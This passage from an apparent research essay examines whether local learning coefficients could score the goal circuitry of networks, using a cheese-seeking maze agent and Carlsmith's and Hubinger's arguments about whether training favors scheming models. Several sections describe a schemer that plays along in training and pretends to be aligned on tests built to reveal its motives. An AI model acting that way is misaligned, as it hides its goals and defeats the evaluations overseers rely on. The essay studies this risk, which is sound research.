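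*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) gives a possible reason why gradient descent would favor a low LLC even when the loss doesn't change. Larsson studied noisy gradient descent with very small steps, starting from weights that already minimize the loss. The noise moves the weights among equally good settings, and the analysis suggests that they drift towards settings with a lower LLC.

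The two-weight loss w₁²w₂⁴, whose lowest points form a cross, shows how this can happen. Away from the crossing, the LLC is 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0 and 1/4 on the line w₂ = 0. In Larsson's heuristic calculation, weights that start on the first line drift to the crossing and then stay on the second line, so their LLC falls from 1/2 to 1/4 while the loss stays at zero.

This could explain the slow fall in phase 3, but Larsson hasn't proved that the full process converges to this limit. The analysis also assumes equally strong noise in every direction and an analytic loss. Elliott and colleagues trained the mouse with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight.

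## Could the circuitry behind a goal be scored?

Comparing whole networks can't tell us whether a difference in score comes from what the networks pursue or from how they perceive and plan. An alternative is to score only the goal circuitry, meaning whatever weights and activity determine which outcome a network pursues. A researcher would need four things:

- a component, which could be a set of weights or an internal feature
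- a loss that measures damage to the goal
- a data distribution on which to compute the loss
- a baseline, because a score of 40 tells us little until we know what other parts score

### A maze agent with channels that track its goal

One of the clearest candidates for goal circuitry is in an agent that solves mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that another group had trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 region of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

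The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. They tried to predict its choice from the distance between the cheese and the corner, and from the walking and straight-line distances between the cheese and the square where the two paths split. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent therefore seems to pursue different goals in different situations.

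A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that works roughly like a map of the maze. By looking at these maps, the researchers found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced these channels' activity with activity recorded in another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the split in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

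The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising one of the layer's 32,768 numbers. The agent then often ignored the cheese and went towards the matching place in the maze. They measured success by averaging the probabilities of the steps leading directly to the target. In small mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked even better, which suggests that the network has cheese-tracking circuits they hadn't found.

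### Two measurements for the maze agent

The 11 channels are activity, but a weight-refined LLC needs weights. If the network's filters have the usual size for this design, 3 by 3, the last convolution before the channels has 11 × 128 × 9 = 12,672 weights that write to them. The next convolution has another 12,672 weights that read from them. An agent that avoided cheese would also have to locate it, so the weights that read from the channels are a better candidate for goal circuitry than the weights that write to them. We could score the reading weights as follows:

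1. Let only these 12,672 weights vary.
2. Use the average KL divergence between the changed agent's move probabilities and the original agent's as the loss.
3. Compute this loss on mazes with the cheese anywhere, and separately on mazes like those used in training.
4. Repeat the measurement for the weights that read from random sets of 11 other channels in the same layer.

The exact score could be anywhere up to 6,336. The loss measures changes in behavior because the agent isn't at a minimum of regret on mazes where the cheese can be anywhere. If we used regret, the sampler could find weights that let the agent collect more cheese than it does with the trained ones. Elliott and colleagues warn that a sampler can end up training the agent in this way. It can also move the weights so far that the agent does no better than a generic policy. Each of their estimates took 144 million grid worlds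 (five chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 grid worlds per step).

The maze agent is one of 15 networks trained by the same group, and the others are useful for comparison. The cheese was always placed in a top-right region, whose size ranged from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 across the networks. When the region is 1 by 1, going to the corner is enough to get the cheese. If we scored each network on regret in its own training mazes, we would expect the cheese-tracking weights to matter little in the 1 by 1 network and more in the others.

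A feature-targeted LLC would not require finding the right weights. The feature could be the log odds that the agent heads for the cheese rather than the corner at the point where the two paths split. All 3.5 million weights would vary, and the loss would be the average squared change in these log odds. The resulting score would include the circuits that Mini and colleagues missed, but also perception, because an agent that misperceives the maze will make different choices.

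We could reduce this problem by scoring the agent's internal record of the cheese's location, first alone and then together with the log odds. The increase in score would be the complexity that the choice adds once the location is fixed. The exact increase can't be negative, because adding a second loss can't enlarge the low-loss region.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published either measurement. Elliott and colleagues suggest measuring weight-refined LLCs in reinforcement learning agents as future work, starting with individual layers.

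### A toy agent with one goal weight

The choice of loss can change what a goal score means, as a toy agent illustrates. Suppose the agent heads for the point

(1 − *g*) · cheese + *g* · corner,

where *g* is a single weight and we freeze all the others. With *g* = 0 the agent goes to the cheese, and with *g* = 1 it goes to the corner. The training loss is the squared distance between the cheese and the point the agent heads for. This equals *g*²D², where D is the distance between the cheese and the corner.

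If the cheese is always in the corner during training, D is zero, so the loss is zero whatever the value of *g*. Halving the tolerance rules out no values, so *g* scores 0. If the cheese can be anywhere and the average of D² is 1, the average loss is *g*². Only values of *g* near zero give a low loss, and *g* scores 1/2.

Now let the loss measure how far the agent's destination moves when we change *g*, on mazes with the cheese anywhere. If training produced the value *g*\*, the average loss is (*g* − *g*\*)², so *g* scores 1/2 in both cases:

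| Position of the cheese in training | Score with the training loss | Score with change in behavior on wider data |
|---|---|---|
| Always in the corner | 0 | 1/2 |
| Anywhere | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With the training loss, the score is 0 because every other value of *g* would have given the same loss. The goal itself may not be short to describe, since training might have left *g* at 0.37, which is an odd goal to put into words.

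The behavioral score reflects how many numbers have to be right. It is 1/2 for both *g* = 0 and *g* = 0.37, so it doesn't give the length of a description either. If the agent had a separate *g* for each of ten types of maze, its goal would score 5, so a goal with many exceptions would score higher than a uniform one. Comparing the two could be useful for the maze agent, whose choices depend on the situation.

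In practice, the difference between the two training situations would also be less sharp. If the cheese were away from the corner in a fraction ε of training mazes, the training loss would be ε*g*². The exact score is 1/2 for any ε above zero, but with the settings used for attention heads, the estimate would be 0.12 when ε = 1 and 0.0015 when ε = 0.01. An estimate near zero could therefore mean that the situations that distinguish the goals are rare in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* showed that when such situations are rare, an agent can have the wrong goal and still do well in training.

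### The counting argument again

Carlsmith's counting argument is that a very wide range of goals would motivate scheming, and therefore good performance in training, while the other goals that lead to good performance are more specific. A low score under the training loss is a version of this argument. If a schemer plays along whatever its final goal is, changing the weights that encode the goal doesn't affect the training loss. So, like *g* when the cheese is always in the corner, those weights score 0, and training wouldn't hold them in place. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the related objection that a schemer's goal might keep shifting between goals that all motivate scheming.

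Evan Hubinger made the distinction between counting goals and describing one in a comment on the post *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). Suppose the simplest aligned goal takes *a* bits to specify, while a particular long-term goal takes *l* bits to make it long-term and *b* more to specify which one it is. If every long-term goal leads to the same behavior in training, the *b* bits can take any value. The comparison is then between *l* and *a*, even if *l* + *b* is larger than *a*.

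For example, let *a* = 100, *l* = 60 and *b* = 70. Each deceptive goal takes 130 bits, so it is more complex than the aligned one. But there are 2⁷⁰ deceptive goals, and if each extra bit halves a goal's probability, together they are about a trillion times as probable as the aligned goal. A score based on the training loss is analogous to *l*, while a score based on a wide enough range of behavior is analogous to *l* + *b*. The training loss is therefore the wrong loss for measuring how complex a particular schemer's goal is, but it is closer to the right one for measuring how much of weight space leads to scheming.

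One of the post's authors replied that there is no reason to expect reasoning about bits in a computer program to carry over to neural networks. The LLC avoids this step because it is defined using the network's own weights. Another commenter thought a sound counting argument would rely on compression or singular learning theory, but was thinking of an argument that networks learn general-purpose search, not that they learn to scheme.

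Measuring behavior on wider data can also miss a schemer's goal. Carlsmith points out that a schemer would pretend to be aligned on tests designed to reveal its motives. If we change its goal and it still pretends, its behavior on those tests stays the same and the goal again scores 0. The data would have to include situations in which the schemer acts on its goal. A feature-targeted LLC that measures change inside the network wouldn't need such situations, but we would have to know which feature represents the goal.

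### Goals that point to shared concepts

A language model that has honesty as a goal presumably uses the same concept of honesty to understand novels and answer questions. A score for all the weights that encode this concept would therefore mostly measure the model's knowledge. Carlsmith, following Hubinger and co-authors, argues that the relevant measure is the extra complexity of using a concept as a goal once the model already has that concept. Hubinger sometimes describes the link from the goal to the concept as a "pointer".

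The weight-refined LLC fits this idea well. If we let only the pointer's weights vary, the frozen part of the network supplies the concept without adding to the score. But it isn't clear that pointers to different concepts would have different scores. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more weights to represent, but an instruction to "go for that" needn't be any longer. If a pointer consists of *k* weights and the loss rises quadratically in all *k* directions, it scores *k*/2 whichever concept it points to.

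Carlsmith also considers a model that stores its concepts in a numbered list, with the simplest first. Pleasure might be number 15 and wabi-sabi number 125,355, so the address for wabi-sabi would take a few more bits. But the LLC could be the same for both. Suppose a single weight selects a concept by rounding to the nearest whole number. Any value between 14.5 and 15.5 selects pleasure equally well, so the weight scores 0, as it would for wabi-sabi. The number of concepts on the list affects how hard it is to find the right interval, but the free energy formula includes that difficulty in a constant term, not in λ. The exact score therefore reflects how precisely a pointer has to be set, but not how many concepts it could have selected.

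### Goals spread over many weights

Mini and colleagues describe the maze agent's goal representations as redundant and distributed. If we score the 11 known channels while the other cheese-tracking circuits stay frozen, the result depends on how the circuits combine. If the network adds up their contributions, each circuit gets a full score, as with duplicated attention heads. If any one circuit is enough, damaging only one has no effect, so each could score 0, even though damaging all of them would change where the agent goes.

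We could let all the known circuits vary together, but this wouldn't help with circuits that nobody has found. The feature-targeted LLC handles redundancy better because it lets every weight vary, but it doesn't identify which weights belong to the goal.

The two experiments on the maze agent also don't show how many weights the goal uses. One number was enough to redirect the agent, but only because the rest of the network converted that number into a series of moves, and that conversion could involve many weights.

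### The goal score and the whole network

Even with an exact score for the goal, we couldn't tell which goal training favors, because a Bayesian learner's preference depends on the LLC of the whole network. The scores of the parts need not add up to the whole network's LLC.

Hubinger's analysis avoids this problem by assuming that the systems differ only in their goals, which Carlsmith doubts. A schemer has to work out why getting reward now will help it later and when to stop playing along. This reasoning might take extra weights. Suppose the scores do add up, the schemer's simpler goal lowers its total by 25, and the extra reasoning raises it by 40. Comparing only the goal scores would favor the schemer, even though its total would be 15 higher.

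We could instead subtract the LLC of everything except the goal weights from the LLC of the whole network. This would include the interactions between the goal and the rest, but it still wouldn't count the schemer's extra reasoning as part of its goal. The result would also be a small difference between two large, noisy estimates. So a goal score is more useful for explaining a difference between whole networks than as a substitute for comparing them.

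### Do networks have goals to score?

Belrose and Pope doubt "goal realism", their name for the view that a network's goal is a distinct object inside it. They defend "goal reductionism", the view that a network learns many habits that different situations trigger. People may describe these habits as pursuing a goal, but that description comes after the behavior.

They also argue that training is unlikely to produce a separate slot for the goal. Quoting Beren Millidge, they point out that a system able to pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one. A specialized system can discard this information and take shortcuts. They add that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained modules.

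One commenter objected that a system trained as a whole can still end up modular, just as organisms have distinct organs even though evolution shaped them as wholes. The commenter also argued that a reductionist could reduce goals to internal mechanisms rather than to behavior. Carlsmith replied that someone who books a flight to New York because they want to go there, for example, has a representation of that goal, which helps explain the booking.

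The maze agent gives some support to both sides. Researchers could redirect it by editing a representation of the cheese's location, which is hard to explain if its goal is only a description of its behavior. But the agent's choices depended on distance, and the edits couldn't send it everywhere in the maze. Mini and colleagues also calculated how the presence of cheese changes the layer's activity. Subtracting this change made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. These limits suggest that researchers can't simply replace one goal with another.

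Belrose and Pope have another argument that applies even if we find something that looks like a goal slot. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for several treatment plans and uses a classifier to pick the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The classifier is an explicit internal objective, and we could score its weights. But the system's behavior also depends on the plans the language model suggests. If the system considered a huge number of plans, it might choose one that exploits the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever instead of operating. The classifier's score therefore wouldn't measure the complexity of the system's actual aims.

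If goal reductionism is right, we can still calculate a feature-targeted LLC for a pattern of behavior, such as choosing the cheese over the corner. Goal reductionism is a larger problem for the simplicity argument, which assumes that two systems can have different goals but be otherwise the same. If the goal is a summary of many habits, changing it means changing those habits, so there is no separate term for the goal's complexity to compare.

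### How large a difference to expect

Carlsmith made two rough estimates of how much complexity a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. The first is for a model that has to store a full description of its goal:

1. Take a model with a trillion weights, and suppose that at most 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty. This gives 10 billion weights.
2. Suppose the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes at most a million weights on average.
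3. If a schemer's goal took only one weight, the schemer would save at most 999,999 weights, or about a millionth of the model.

This estimate, which Carlsmith considers conservative, overstates the saving because a schemer also needs to understand honesty. The second estimate therefore counts only the pointer. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could become goals, 50 bits are enough to identify any one of them. Assuming that each weight stores one bit and that the simplest suitable goal for a non-schemer needs a pointer of average length, a schemer saves at most 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith offers this estimate as an aid to intuition and expects the details to be tricky.

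The assumption of an efficient code matters a lot. If a model stores its pointer as a direction in a residual stream of 10,000 numbers, the pointer could have an LLC of up to 5,000, compared with at most 25 if it were encoded in fifty weights.

A small share of the weights can also make a large difference to a Bayesian learner, because the free energy formula depends on the absolute difference in LLC, not the size of the model. If two solutions have equal loss and their LLCs differ by 25, the odds in favor of the simpler one are about *n*²⁵ to 1, which is 10¹⁵⁰ to 1 when *n* is a million data points. If the pointer is a fixed 50-bit address, the odds are at most about 10¹⁵ to 1, however much data there is.

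But a tiny difference in loss would cancel this advantage. If we count a trillion training tokens as data points, an LLC difference of 25 changes the free energy by 25 · log(10¹²), or about 691 units. A loss gap of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per token has the same effect. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning substantially outweighs the benefit of its simpler goal. By this calculation, even a tiny disadvantage would be enough, at least for a Bayesian learner, but nobody has measured how large the actual disadvantage is.

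Carlsmith also notes that assuming a very strong preference for simple goals leads to strange predictions. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with that goal. Carlsmith is skeptical of such predictions, and the maze agent offers weak support for this view, since its two apparent goals, the cheese and the corner, were both closely related to its training.

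### Could present estimates detect it?

For whole networks, a difference of 25 is smaller than the variation between training runs. The scores of Elliott and colleagues' cheese-seeking agents had a standard deviation of about 85, even though the agents all followed the same policy. If agents with two different goals varied this much, a standard test would need about 180 networks per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 25. Training that many networks may be feasible for small agents, but not for the largest language models.

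Larger models would also need much more precise estimates. The LLC of a model with a trillion weights can't exceed 500 billion. Even if it were a thousandth of this limit, or 500 million, a difference of 25 would be one part in 20 million.

Current samplers may not reach such precision. A 10% error in a score of 329, the average for the cheese-seeking agents, would be larger than 25. The error would matter less if it were the same for both networks, but we can't count on this, because no theorem ensures that SGLD converges. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) shows how to calculate exact LLCs for a broad class of models with two weights. Researchers can use these values to calibrate samplers, but the models are far smaller than the maze agent.

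Scoring only the pointer would make the difference much easier to see. If 50 weights determine a non-schemer's goal and the loss constrains all of them independently, their exact score is 25, compared with 0 for a schemer whose goal doesn't affect the training loss. With the attention-head settings, the estimate for these 50 weights would be about 6 if each direction had a steepness of 1, but less than 0.1 if it were 0.01. For comparison, most attention heads in the two-layer transformer scored between 20 and 50. An estimate might therefore detect a pointer with large effects on behavior but miss one that rarely matters.

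We would first have to find the pointer. Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels by looking at 128 maps, which was possible because the channels have the same layout as the maze. A concept like honesty has no location on a map, and a language model may represent it in many places. It would be more realistic to start with small agents. For example, we could train agents to choose between two equally visible objects, giving one agent a single rule and others rules with five or ten exceptions. If the goal scores didn't rise with the number of exceptions, we would have little reason to trust them in a language model.
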